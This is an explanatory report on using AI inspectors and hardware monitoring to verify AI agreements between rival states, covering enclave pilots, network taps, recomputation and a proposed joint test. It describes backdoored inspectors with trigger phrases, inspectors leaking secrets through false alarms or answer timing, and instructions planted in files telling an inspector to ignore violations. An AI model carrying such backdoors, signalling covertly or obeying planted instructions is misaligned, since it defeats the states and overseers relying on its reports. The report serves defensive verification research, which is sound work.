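Rival states might be slow to adopt AI-based verification because a model could have hidden behavior. For example, someone could train it to inspect honestly except when it comes across a certain phrase. British and Norwegian inspectors could take apart a spare information barrier and compare it with the design. They could also compare two copies of a model, but if both contained the same hidden behavior, the copies would match perfectly, and picking one at random wouldn't help.

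A corrupted AI inspector could send a secret message through a permitted answer. A commenter on *Auditor in a box* gives the example of a model that raises a false alarm whenever it finds that the host is using a certain training technique. The host would win its appeal, but its rival would have learned that the host uses the technique. The commenter suggests using five models from five countries and accepting the majority answer. If each model had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be less than 1 percent. But models are often trained on similar data and can share weaknesses, so the protection could be much weaker.

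The host can also try to manipulate the inspector by planting text in the files it reads, such as an instruction to ignore violations. Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep such text from the inspector, which has to read the files. But the system keeps a signed record of everything the inspector reads, so planted instructions leave evidence. This may deter a company that fears a lawsuit. It is less useful against a state, which could refuse to decrypt the record, and no court could easily force it to.

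Both sides will want to examine the model before they trust it, but a host with its own copy can practice on it until it finds a way to fool it. Withholding the model from the host would make practice harder, but the host would then have to expose its secrets to a system it hasn't examined.

An AI inspector might also misjudge whether its environment is secure. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, explain that AI agents have no built-in way to tell a secure environment from an insecure one. Unlike a human inspector, who can look around the room, an agent can judge only from the evidence it receives as text.

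Unexplained judgments are another difficulty. The inspectors who refused to confirm the plutonium in Jülich could point to a frozen camera and an unchecked cart. Rowstron's inspecting side receives only the answer, so if the answer is "false", its diplomats have no details to confront the host with. Longer explanations would help them but might give away secrets. According to a mathematical analysis in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even accurate transcripts of AI systems' arguments can gradually reveal a substantial amount of hidden information.

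A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It works well for exact mathematical statements, but a claim that a program's purpose matches its description is not a statement of that kind. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers a similar difficulty with an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to assess fitness for work. Checking the assessment takes a doctor's judgment, and a doctor normally has to see the records.

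Frequent model releases could make an AI inspector outdated before rival states finish approving it. MIRI notes that developers release new models often and keep changing their designs. Suppose approval takes nine months and a better model comes out every three months. The inspector would be three versions behind once approved, and the host might be using a newer model to write deceptive files. If the states updated the inspector, they would have to repeat at least some of the checks. Members of the Open Skies Treaty had a mild version of this problem in their dispute over Russia's digital cameras.

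Finally, answers that look harmless individually can together reveal a secret. Someone could discover a 256-bit encryption key by asking 256 yes-or-no questions, one for each bit. Rowstron's limit of 40 questions prevents this in one session, but seven sessions would be enough. A signed plan would let the host reject such an obvious series of questions, but subtler ones are harder to spot. Daley warns that a series of routine reports on computing could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications.

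### Could better analysis make hosts share less?

Daley argues that these problems can make one another worse. A host that fears what a rival's AI could infer from its data will share less. The inspecting state is then less certain that the host is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis can recover some of the missing evidence, but it also gives the host another reason to withhold data.

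In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is possible only if the inspecting side needs less access than the host can tolerate. Suppose that, on an invented scale of access from 0 to 100, the inspecting side needs at least 40 and the host can tolerate at most 60. Better AI lets the inspecting side catch the same amount of cheating with only 25. But the host knows that its rival can now learn more from any given data, so it lowers its maximum too. If the new maximum is 35, a deal is still possible, but the range of access both sides would accept has shrunk from 20 points to 10. If the new maximum is 20, no deal is possible, even though the monitoring has improved.

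Daley is therefore right that better analysis can make agreement harder, but whether it does depends on which of the two figures falls further. Nobody has measured either figure for AI.

One reply is to keep the better analysis away from the rival's own analysts. Daley calls the aim "filterability", meaning that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else and the host can check what the inspecting side collects and keeps. An AI inspector would be one way to do this. If it worked, a better inspector would need less access without teaching the inspecting side much more about the host. But Daley regards it as conjecture that any system for monitoring advanced computing could achieve filterability against a hostile state.

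Another reply is that a host that refuses inspections may protect less than it thinks, because a rival can still use AI to analyze satellite images and other outside evidence. This argument is reasonable for facts visible from outside, such as the size of a data center. It is weaker for secrets inside the building, where even a short answer from an inspector could confirm a rival's guess.

Daley also recommends joint tests of what a system detects and what other information it leaks, but expects them to slow the cycle of suspicion rather than end it. The Open Skies Treaty gives some support for this expectation, because its 30-centimeter rule limited the resolution of the images but not what analysts could later learn from them with better software.

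## What tests of AI verification have been run?

By December 2026, companies, researchers and government institutes had tested several parts of an AI verification system, but there was no public evidence that rival governments had jointly tested any of them.

| Who took part | Test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One research group | Recomputing a small model's output exactly | Completed |
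| One research group | Limiting the data links between AI chips | Completed |
| One company | Recomputation on a rack of AI chips | Under way |
| A developer and outside testers | Confidential test of a public model | Completed in 2024 |
| A developer and outside testers | Confidential test of a private Google model | Completed in 2026 |
| A developer and outside testers | Attacks on verification equipment for 16 AI chips | Under way |
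| Friendly governments | Singapore and South Korea's test of AI agents | Completed |
| Rival governments | Monitoring data centers through network taps | Proposed |

### A rehearsal without real secrets

When an outside body tests an AI company's model, the company doesn't want to hand over the model, and the testers don't want to reveal their questions, because the company could train the model to pass. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the AI company Anthropic tried putting both the model and the questions into a trusted execution environment, also called a secure enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial.

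The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. Each side supplied a made-up version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the original. Both sides then reviewed and signed all the code. The enclave, on a computer in Microsoft's cloud, ran the model on the five rows, sent the results to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

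The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. A real evaluation would involve more code and more valuable secrets, so reaching agreement would probably take much longer.

Both sides still had to trust the chipmakers, AMD and NVIDIA, and relied on services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA to confirm which software the enclave was running. They could have chosen a different service, but would then have had to trust its operator. The test also let the researcher see the model's internal layout, which a company would normally want to hide.

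The test doesn't support Harack's April 2026 claim that companies and institutes could apply this approach "at scale today". Its organizers left large systems for future work and warned that the timing of messages between many chips might leak secrets. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that secure enclaves are typically still unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. OpenMined later announced a second attempt in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, where it acknowledged that the 2024 test had not achieved the main goal, which was for two organizations to protect real secrets from each other.

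### Google's model and secret questions

The second attempt used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outside testers had evaluated one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and without showing Google their questions.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running on one NVIDIA chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, supplied and encrypted questions on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and its staff judged the answers. The questions came from a reserve that the benchmark organization MLCommons had never shown to any model. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful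 in Singapore.

Both sides had code to protect as well as data. They planned to show each other their code with the secret parts blacked out. Software would then confirm that the hidden parts used only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data out of the enclave. But Gemini depended on Google's own private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. Some code therefore remained uninspected, and AVERI went ahead knowing this.

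An enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against them. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. It also supplied the enclave's operating system, and outsiders can't rebuild the finished version from the published code to check that the two match. Google's services checked and signed the statement identifying the software. AVERI therefore depended partly on Google's own software and services to protect it against Google. That may have been a reasonable risk for a nonprofit working with a willing company, but a Chinese inspector in an American data center would have less reason to accept it.

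Trask and colleagues report no scores. The pilot shows that a large company and outside testers can complete the legal agreements and code reviews when real secrets are at stake. The researchers describe no attempt to steal either side's data, so the pilot provides little evidence about how well the enclave would resist a determined thief.

Trail of Bits did look for weaknesses when it audited a similar system at Meta. That system uses enclaves built on AMD and NVIDIA technology so that AI can summarize WhatsApp messages without the company being able to read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe enough that attackers could have used them to get around the privacy protections. Google's system may have had fewer or more problems, but the audit found flaws that a routine demonstration could easily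 have missed.

The US government has begun its own work on confidential testing. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute. The two organizations plan to use OpenMined's software to evaluate AI systems whose data, models or test questions must stay secret, including for national security reasons.

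### Network taps and recomputation

A test inside one enclave doesn't show what the rest of a data center is doing. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a system for that larger task in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (June 2026). Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya says researchers in the field have mostly agreed on a similar minimum system.

Suppose a host declares that a data center is only answering users' requests with an approved model, but the inspecting side suspects that it is also training a new one. Under Cankaya's design, the two sides first put network taps on the cables that connect groups of AI chips to the outside. Each tap copies the passing traffic and calculates fingerprints of it. The host keeps the traffic, and the inspecting side receives only the fingerprints.

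Later, the inspecting side picks some of the fingerprints at random. The host must then feed the corresponding data into a small group of computers in its own data center that aren't connected to outside networks. If the host has changed the data, the fingerprints won't match.

These computers redo a sample of the declared work, which is called recomputation. If the approved model produced an answer, running it again on the same request should give the same answer. Other software, possibly including an AI inspector, then checks whether the work broke any rules.

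The host, the inspecting side and a third party each supply one set of hardware, built from different components, so the two sides don't have to trust the same computer. All three sets receive the same data, and a result can leave only if their outputs match. Cankaya chose this arrangement partly because nuclear verification researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

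The parts that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. One is a splitter, which uses fused strands of glass fiber to copy a light signal. Splitters give the host a copy of everything the taps and the inspecting side's computers send out. The host can then calculate the fingerprints itself and confirm that the taps are sending nothing else.

A host that can't produce the matching data has failed the check. A different answer on recomputation is harder to interpret, because the host may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, no result comes out and the two sides have to investigate. Each disagreement can reveal a bit of information, so the inspecting side could cause disagreements on purpose. The parties would therefore need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

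Cankaya's goal is for the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It should also take weeks or months to install, using existing parts. Cankaya lists basic questions that engineers still have to answer, such as how to install and power the taps securely. The design works only for data centers the inspecting side knows about. In an online discussion of the design, Cankaya agreed that hidden data centers were a very important problem, but expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

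### How many records would inspectors have to check?

Recomputing everything would require about as much computing as the original work. Random checks are far cheaper. If a share *p* of the host's records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

provided that every check of a false record exposes it.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
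|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, so checking a huge data center takes about as much work as checking a small one. But a small share of a huge data center's work is still a lot of computing. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day. After 3,000 successful checks, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of requests were false, but up to 17 million requests a day could still be false. Negotiators would have to decide whether a host could do anything dangerous with that much computing.

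False alarms are a bigger difficulty. Commenters on the design argued that a host could hide cheating among them, because inspectors would get used to explaining alarms away. If inspectors made 3,000 checks a day and one honest record in a thousand failed for technical reasons, they would see about three false alarms a day. If the host also falsified one record in a thousand, they would see about six alarms a day, and no single alarm would prove cheating.

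Over a month, however, the totals would be about 90 and 180, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. The inspectors would notice it only if they already knew how often honest records failed. Cankaya also says the system must be tested to find the usual causes of false alarms. A host that planned to cheat would have reason to make the false-alarm rate look high during a trial, so the inspectors would need to understand the errors as well as count them.

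Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the shared computers, so that the host never has to put private data into a machine its rival supplied. But they are slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. That is enough to be useful if the requests are sampled at random, but the proofs still don't reproduce the exact rounding in an AI chip's arithmetic.

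### Can a computer repeat an AI model's work exactly?

Recomputation would cause disputes if an honest host's work came out differently the second time. AI models often give slightly different results when rerun, because chips round numbers after each step and may add them in a different order. A chip that rounded to whole numbers would get 11 if it added 0.4, 0.4 and 10 in that order, but only 10 if it started with the 10. Real chips round much more finely, but a model does so many calculations that a tiny difference can change a word in its answer. If inspectors allowed for such differences, a dishonest host could use that allowance to hide information in the answers.

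Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern software for running AI models gives exactly repeatable results if the inspecting side knows the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes constantly, and the host can record it as a single number. Cankaya recomputed the output of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using software that imitated the order in which the original chip added numbers.

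One critic in the online discussion argued that exact repetition would require freezing all the software in a data center. Cankaya replied that most software for answering requests was already repeatable. The critic agreed but maintained that training was harder. Cankaya suggests starting with checks on how requests are answered and audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That would leave a gap in an agreement meant to stop a rival from training a new model, because an audit can examine only models the host admits to having.

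A cruder method tries to prevent training without recomputing anything. Chips exchange much more data with one another when training a model than when answering requests. Limiting the links between small groups of chips should therefore keep them from training a large model efficiently while still letting them answer requests. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits distinguished the two kinds of work. Amodo, a hardware engineering company, has separately built a prototype that limits the links. The method reveals little about the host's work, but it can't show whether the model answering requests is approved.

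According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the researchers Hausenloy and Li tested an early AI inspector by giving Anthropic's model Claude readings of power, temperature and memory use from AI chips. They used Claude to assess whether the chips were training a model or answering requests, and roughly how large the model was. The demonstration used one team's data, and no host tried to deceive the inspector.

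### Pilots under way

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. It combines network taps with DiFR, a method that compares results statistically rather than requiring an exact match. The company describes the pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* but gives no error rates. It is also working on ways to wipe a computer's memory and prove that nothing remains. In one approach, inspectors fill the memory with random data and then ask the host for samples of it. The host can't supply them if it has secretly kept something else there.

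Lucid Computing, a startup, is setting up an adversarial test of monitoring equipment. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes fitting the equipment to two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers will keep doing the institute's normal work. The equipment is supposed to confirm where the chips are, what they are being used for and which model they are running.

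The institute's security experts will then attack the system, following a test plan that they write and Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before testing begins, the two sides will agree on rules for publishing the results, including failures. As far as is known, most of the nuclear trials had no such team trying to defeat the system.

Lucid has published targets but no results so far. The system is meant to detect network traffic above an agreed limit and unauthorized movement of the chips, and to estimate the amount of computing from electricity use to within 10 percent. An error of 10 percent may be acceptable for 16 chips, but with 100,000 chips the same error would let a host hide the work of 10,000. Random errors would mostly average out over so many chips, but a consistent error, like the one in the seismic estimates of Soviet yields, would not.

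Lucid acknowledges that it doesn't know how to expand from two servers to a large data center, and that the system isn't good enough for a treaty. The project is due to take 18 months. Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the field has made good progress on the mathematical methods but much less on turning them into working equipment. Amodo rated physical security and installing taps as "not on track", and said nobody had begun attacking recomputation systems to find their weaknesses.

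Like Harack, participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* doubted that secure hardware alone would be enough against a powerful state. Measurements from outside the chips, such as electricity use, might be harder to fake, and they reveal less about the host's commercial secrets because they are coarse. Lucid's plan to combine secure hardware with outside measurements is therefore sensible, although the experts testing it will be attacking equipment that their own institute agreed to install.

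### Joint tests by national AI institutes

Governments on good terms have also tested AI models together. Singapore AISI (2026) describes a joint exercise with South Korea's AI safety institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data, for example by including a password in a message or sending internal information outside the organization. The two institutes agreed on the main features of the software that let the agents use tools, and on how to judge the results. Each then built its own simulated workplace to see whether the choice of workplace affected the findings.

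Because the institutes used separate workplaces, a disagreement between their results could reveal a mistake that both might have made in a shared one. But the disagreement could also be due to chance. Suppose each institute runs 100 tasks, and the agent leaks data in 10 of them in one workplace and 16 in the other. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the agent were equally likely to leak data in both. Yet if the rule allowed leaks in at most 12 percent of tasks, one institute would pass the agent and the other would fail it. Rivals would then have a strong reason to choose the result they preferred, as American and Soviet seismologists did in 1959.

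Verifying an agreement requires much more than evaluating a model together. The institutes in Singapore and South Korea wanted to know how agents behave. Neither had promised to limit anything or had reason to suspect the other of hiding a model. If two rivals agreed to use only models that had passed a safety test, they would also have to check that the model in use was the one they had tested and that no untested model was running elsewhere.

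Researchers are making some progress on the first of those checks, proving which version of a model is running. It received considerable attention at the AViD workshop, partly because companies also want to know if an insider has tampered with their models. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's answers to link them to a particular set of weights. Such signatures would be useful for a treaty, but they can't reveal a second model that the host never declared.

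### Where the United States and China stand

Political interest in verification grew in the second half of 2026. In a July 28 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Amodo presents verification technology as a way for the United States and China to pace this development without trusting each other. It cites the 1988 yield experiment as an inspiration, but no Chinese organization is known to be involved in its pilot.

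After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't give either government a way to check what the other reports.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control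 of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a promise would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would need to see how a rival's armed forces make decisions in combat. Neither network taps nor recomputation could show whether an officer had considered a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

No joint American and Chinese test of AI verification technology is publicly known, whether run by the two governments or by research groups they support. The two countries now have an official dialogue in which they could propose one.

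## How would rivals set up a joint test of AI-based verification?

To propose a joint test, the two governments would have to decide what to check, on whose machines, and how many mistakes to accept. The following design is an illustration that no government has proposed, and most of its numbers are invented.

Two rival states could test whether an AI inspector can tell from a data center's confidential records if the host has kept a mock agreement. The host would sometimes break the agreement's made-up rules on purpose. The states would take turns as host, because an inspector that works well on one country's computers might make mistakes on the other's, just as the Nevada formula gave wrong results for explosions in Kazakhstan.

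### The rule and the records

The rule has to be narrow enough for both sides to agree on what breaks it. Amodo recommends defining a few claims that outsiders can check, while the host withholds model weights, customer data and other unrelated details. IFP lists possible rules for mock agreements. One of the simpler ones would let a data center answer users' requests but not train a new model from scratch. Another would allow one kind of training only if its purpose was to make models safer, a condition that IFP thinks may be impossible to verify even in principle.

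In the example, no server may spend more than six minutes of any hour training a model. This allowance lets engineers run small experiments. A host could still train for five minutes an hour on every server, so a real treaty would also need to limit total training time across all servers.

The host sets up 42 servers, each with eight AI chips. Every hour, it saves a file for each server listing the jobs that ran, the software, the electricity used and the data sent over the network. This produces 1,008 files a day, or about 30,000 in a 30-day test. An advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to IFP, so the equipment would probably cost $10 million or more unless companies lent it.

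The servers run public models on public text, so the files contain no real secrets. When the plan calls for a violation, the host actually trains a model. Fake records would be cheaper, but a program that invents electricity readings may make them too regular, and the inspector could learn to recognize the fakes instead of the violations.

Harmless records also let both sides open every file after the test and find out why the inspector went wrong, which they could not do with real secrets. But 42 servers doing planned work are much tidier than a commercial data center, where the inspector would probably make more mistakes. If the first round went well, a second could use commercial records that the host considers only mildly sensitive.

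### One shared inspector or two?

The inspector reads each file and answers "kept", "broken" or "can't tell". The two states could share one inspector by examining an openly available model together, installing it on one machine and accepting its answers. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for safety tests that protects the data of a model's owner and an auditor who don't trust each other. The prototype runs in a trusted execution environment, so both parties still have to trust the chip.

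Rivals may not find a chip they both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to find hidden changes in chips. The survey concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch such a change after installation.

With two inspectors, each state brings its own machine and its own model. Both machines stand in the host's building and read the same files. The inspecting side relies on its own machine to detect violations. The host relies on a simple gate, which it can examine, to let out only the agreed answers.

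This arrangement also lets the inspecting side keep its model secret from the host, while the gate limits what the unfamiliar model can reveal.

The table assumes that each inspector misses 5 percent of violations, raises a false alarm on one honest file in 1,000, and makes its mistakes independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Violations missed | False alarms per 1,000 honest files | Main weakness |
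|---|---|---|---|
| One shared inspector | 5% | 1 | A hidden flaw could spoil every answer |
| Two inspectors, alarm if either flags a file | 0.25% | 2 | The inspecting side's machine could use false alarms to send messages |
| Two inspectors, alarm only if both flag a file | 9.75% | 0.001 | The host's machine could block every alarm |

Rivals should let either machine raise an alarm rather than require both to flag a file, since a dishonest host could then block every alarm by programming its machine never to flag anything. An alarm should only start a review, not count as a finding of guilt.

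The 0.25 percent figure is optimistic, though, because the two models may share weaknesses. If the second inspector misses half of the violations that the first one misses, the pair misses 2.5 percent, ten times as many. IFP expects using AI inspectors to be "a constant cat-and-mouse game" and would look for agreement between several methods. An electricity meter could provide another check. Text hidden in the files can't change its readings, although a host could try to disguise its power use.

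Two inspectors cost more than one, and someone has to settle their disagreements. Rivals still have a good reason to pay for two, though friendly governments would probably do better to share one.

### Hiding the violations

The host's team plants 60 training runs among the 30,000 files. The inspecting side doesn't know how many there are or where they are. If the host chose the hours itself, it could pick hours that made the violations especially easy or hard to see, depending on the result it wanted.

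The two sides can choose the timing at random while keeping it secret from the inspecting side. The host picks a secret random number and gives the inspecting side a fingerprint of it, and the inspecting side replies with a random number of its own. A program that both sides have read turns the two numbers into a schedule. Only the host knows both numbers, so only the host can run the program during the test. After the test, the host reveals its number, and the inspecting side checks it against the fingerprint and runs the program again. Cankaya and colleagues use a similar coin-flip procedure to fill in labels on network traffic, so that neither side can hide a message in them.

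The host breaks the rule at randomly chosen times, but people have to decide how to disguise the violations. IFP says early evidence suggests that telling training from answering requests may be trivial if nobody tries to hide the difference. Almost any inspector would therefore score well on a test with sixty undisguised violations.

A state that expects to cheat later also has a reason to keep its best tricks out of the test. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* points out that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the system and use only the methods that work reliably. The two states could hire outside specialists to invent some of the disguises and pay them for each one that succeeds. This would help, but outsiders probably wouldn't think of everything an intelligence service would.

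The host should also plant equipment faults, such as a broken power sensor on 20 occasions. An inspector that calls every odd reading a violation would do well on the training runs but would mistake these faults for violations.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the inspector catches all 60 violations. It might still miss some in the future, because an inspector that misses a share *p* of violations has a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> of catching all *n* of them. The 95 percent upper limit is the largest *p* for which this chance is at least 5 percent:

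1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

Sixty cases without a miss support the claim that the inspector's miss rate is below about 5 percent. That limit rises quickly if there are any misses.

| Planted violations | Missed | 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 1 | 8% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |

Failing an inspector for a single miss in 60 violations would be harsh, because one that misses only 1 percent of violations would fail 45 percent of the time. If the two sides agreed beforehand to allow one miss, the same inspector would pass 88 percent of the time, while one that misses 8 percent would pass only about 4 percent of the time.

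How low the miss rate has to be depends on what the host could gain by cheating, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses a simpler rule from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If the penalty is twice what a state hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 50 percent is enough. However, governments would find it very hard to agree on the size of those penalties and gains.

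The upper limits in the table assume that the cases are independent. If the host's team invents six tricks and uses each one ten times, the 60 cases test those six thoroughly but provide little evidence about a seventh. If none of the six fools the inspector, the result shows only that fewer than about 39 percent of similar tricks would. Using 60 different tricks, even crude ones, would be better than repeating a few clever ones many times.

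Honest files are easy to produce, so the test can measure false alarms more precisely. At 1,000 checks a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about one false alarm a day. By the same formula, 3,000 honest files with no alarm would show that the rate was probably below 0.1 percent. The servers produce that many in three days. But files from the same machine on the same afternoon have a lot in common, so spreading the test over a month is safer.

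One false alarm a day adds up to 365 a year. If the host broke the rule in one file that year and the inspector caught it, only one of the 366 alarms would be real.

A big data center would produce far more files than the example, so the inspecting side might check only a random sample. The sampling formula for recomputation also applies here. If 0.1 percent of records are false, Cankaya and colleagues put the chance of detecting at least one in 3,200 checks at 96 percent. An inspector that randomly missed 5 percent of false records would lower this only to 95 percent, because the sample would usually contain several false records.

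But if a particular disguise fools the inspector every time, the chance of detection is zero no matter how many files the inspector reads. Finding one such disguise during the test would be more useful than slightly lowering the average miss rate.

### Measuring what leaks

An accurate inspector could still reveal too much. A choice among three answers carries at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the inspector gives the inspecting side an answer for every file, up to about 1,600 bits can leave the building each day. Giving one answer a week for all the files lowers the limit to about 1.6 bits a week. *Auditor in a box* proposes a similar limit, one bit a week, for some repeated audits.

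However, nobody can tell from a weekly answer of "broken" which server to look at. In the example, the inspecting side receives the weekly answer, while the answers for individual files stay locked in the host's building. If the answer is "broken", the dispute panel can look at the files the inspector flagged.

Information can also escape in ways these limits don't cover. A corrupted inspector might answer quickly if the host uses a certain technique and slowly if it doesn't. To prevent this, Cankaya and colleagues adjust the timing of the fingerprints leaving their device, and the gate in the example releases every answer at a fixed hour.

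To test whether these precautions work, the host puts 100 mock secrets in its records and tosses a coin to set each one to one of two values. One secret might be whether the servers use a certain training shortcut. The inspecting side's analysts then try to guess all 100 from everything their side received, including the results of any appeals.

They should get about 50 right by luck, and would get 59 or more less than 5 percent of the time. If they get a share *q* right, the amount that leaked per secret is at least roughly

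1 + *q* log<sub>2</sub> *q* + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *q*)

bits. For 75 correct guesses out of 100, that comes to about 0.19 bits per secret, or 19 bits altogether. A poor score is less informative, because better analysts might have done more with the same material.

The analysts should also be free to choose each question after seeing the last answer. Suppose a data center has 1,024 chips and the host wants to hide how many it used for a job. The inspecting side asks whether the job used more than 512. If the answer is no, it asks about 256, and so on. Each question looks like a reasonable check of a slightly different rule, but ten answers reveal the exact number. Any limit on questions therefore has to cover the whole agreement, not just one session. The organizers can let the analysts guess again after every session to see how quickly their score rises.

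The host needs its own version of planted violations. In some weeks, the organizers could secretly replace the inspector with one they had trained to leak a mock secret through false alarms. The host's experts would know this might happen but not when. If the experts failed to notice the leak, the host would have a good reason not to give the system access to real secrets.

### Settling disputes

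Eventually the machines will give conflicting results, or the host will dispute an alarm. For these cases, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* calls for an agreed procedure that reveals more information at each step and ends by attributing the problem to technical error or malice.

In the example, a panel has one member from each state and a third whom both accept. It first has the machines read the file again. If that doesn't settle the matter, the host can submit more evidence. The panel may then read the file itself and finally examine the server. The panel has three days to decide.

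Because the host committed itself to the schedule in advance, the organizers can compare the panel's decisions with what really happened, which they couldn't do in a real dispute. They can count how often the panel mistook a broken sensor for cheating and how often the host convinced the panel that a real violation was innocent.

*Auditor in a box* argues that a good appeals procedure allows designers to make the inspector more sensitive, since an honest host can show that an alarm was false. But if a more sensitive inspector raised ten false alarms a day, the host would have to make ten appeals, and each could reveal a little more about its work. The test should therefore separately measure how much information leaks through appeals.

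In the example, both states take part willingly. A real host could refuse to let the panel near a server, and a trial on borrowed equipment won't show whether it would refuse.

### IFP's competition and data center

IFP wants its proposed consortium of government and industry to hold an "adversarial grand challenge". The consortium would first ask AI companies and governments which agreements might be useful. Teams, perhaps from national AI institutes or companies, would then submit verification systems. Judges would check the systems for weaknesses on paper and choose the best ones.

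Each winning team would get a budget and a small cluster of AI chips, using less than a megawatt of power, for real AI work. The teams would then make a series of mock agreements with one another. They could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one.

The review on paper matters because the contest would miss some attacks. IFP's examples are blackmailing an employee and building a secret weakness into the hardware. IFP also concedes that the contestants could not match what the best state attackers might do against a real agreement.

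The competition would probably find more new tricks than the worked example, because the teams would have money at stake and freedom to experiment. It would be worse at estimating miss rates. If no team broke an agreement successfully, the organizers could not easily tell whether the verification was good or the teams had not tried very hard. The two designs would work well in sequence, with a competition to collect tricks and then a controlled test to measure how often each succeeds. Lucid Computing and others are already developing the idea of a competition, according to IFP.

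IFP also wants the consortium to build a complete pilot data center with verification equipment. Neither the competition nor the worked example would show whether all the parts work together at a reasonable cost. IFP expects this to take several attempts and wants American intelligence agencies to look for ways around the system.

Some verification equipment gives spies and disloyal staff more ways to steal from a data center, so IFP recommends keeping America's most sensitive models in a different building from the one being verified. That may be right for a pilot, but an agreement that exempted the most secure data centers would leave out the ones a rival most wanted to check.

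China would also have reasons to distrust the project. IFP accepts that involving the US government might make foreign governments less confident in the technology. It says those governments would ideally take part or at least be able to see the work, but it considers speed more important. The same report recommends more spying on Chinese AI companies and tighter controls on chips.

IFP's report suggests that the United States and China use their dialogue to discuss which verification technologies to adopt, and whether to audit each other or rely on a third party. It also recommends that the international network of AI institutes cooperate with countries outside the network that have similar institutes, including China. The two countries could ask for a joint test at this stage, before either had committed to the other's equipment.

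### The Safe AI Forum paper

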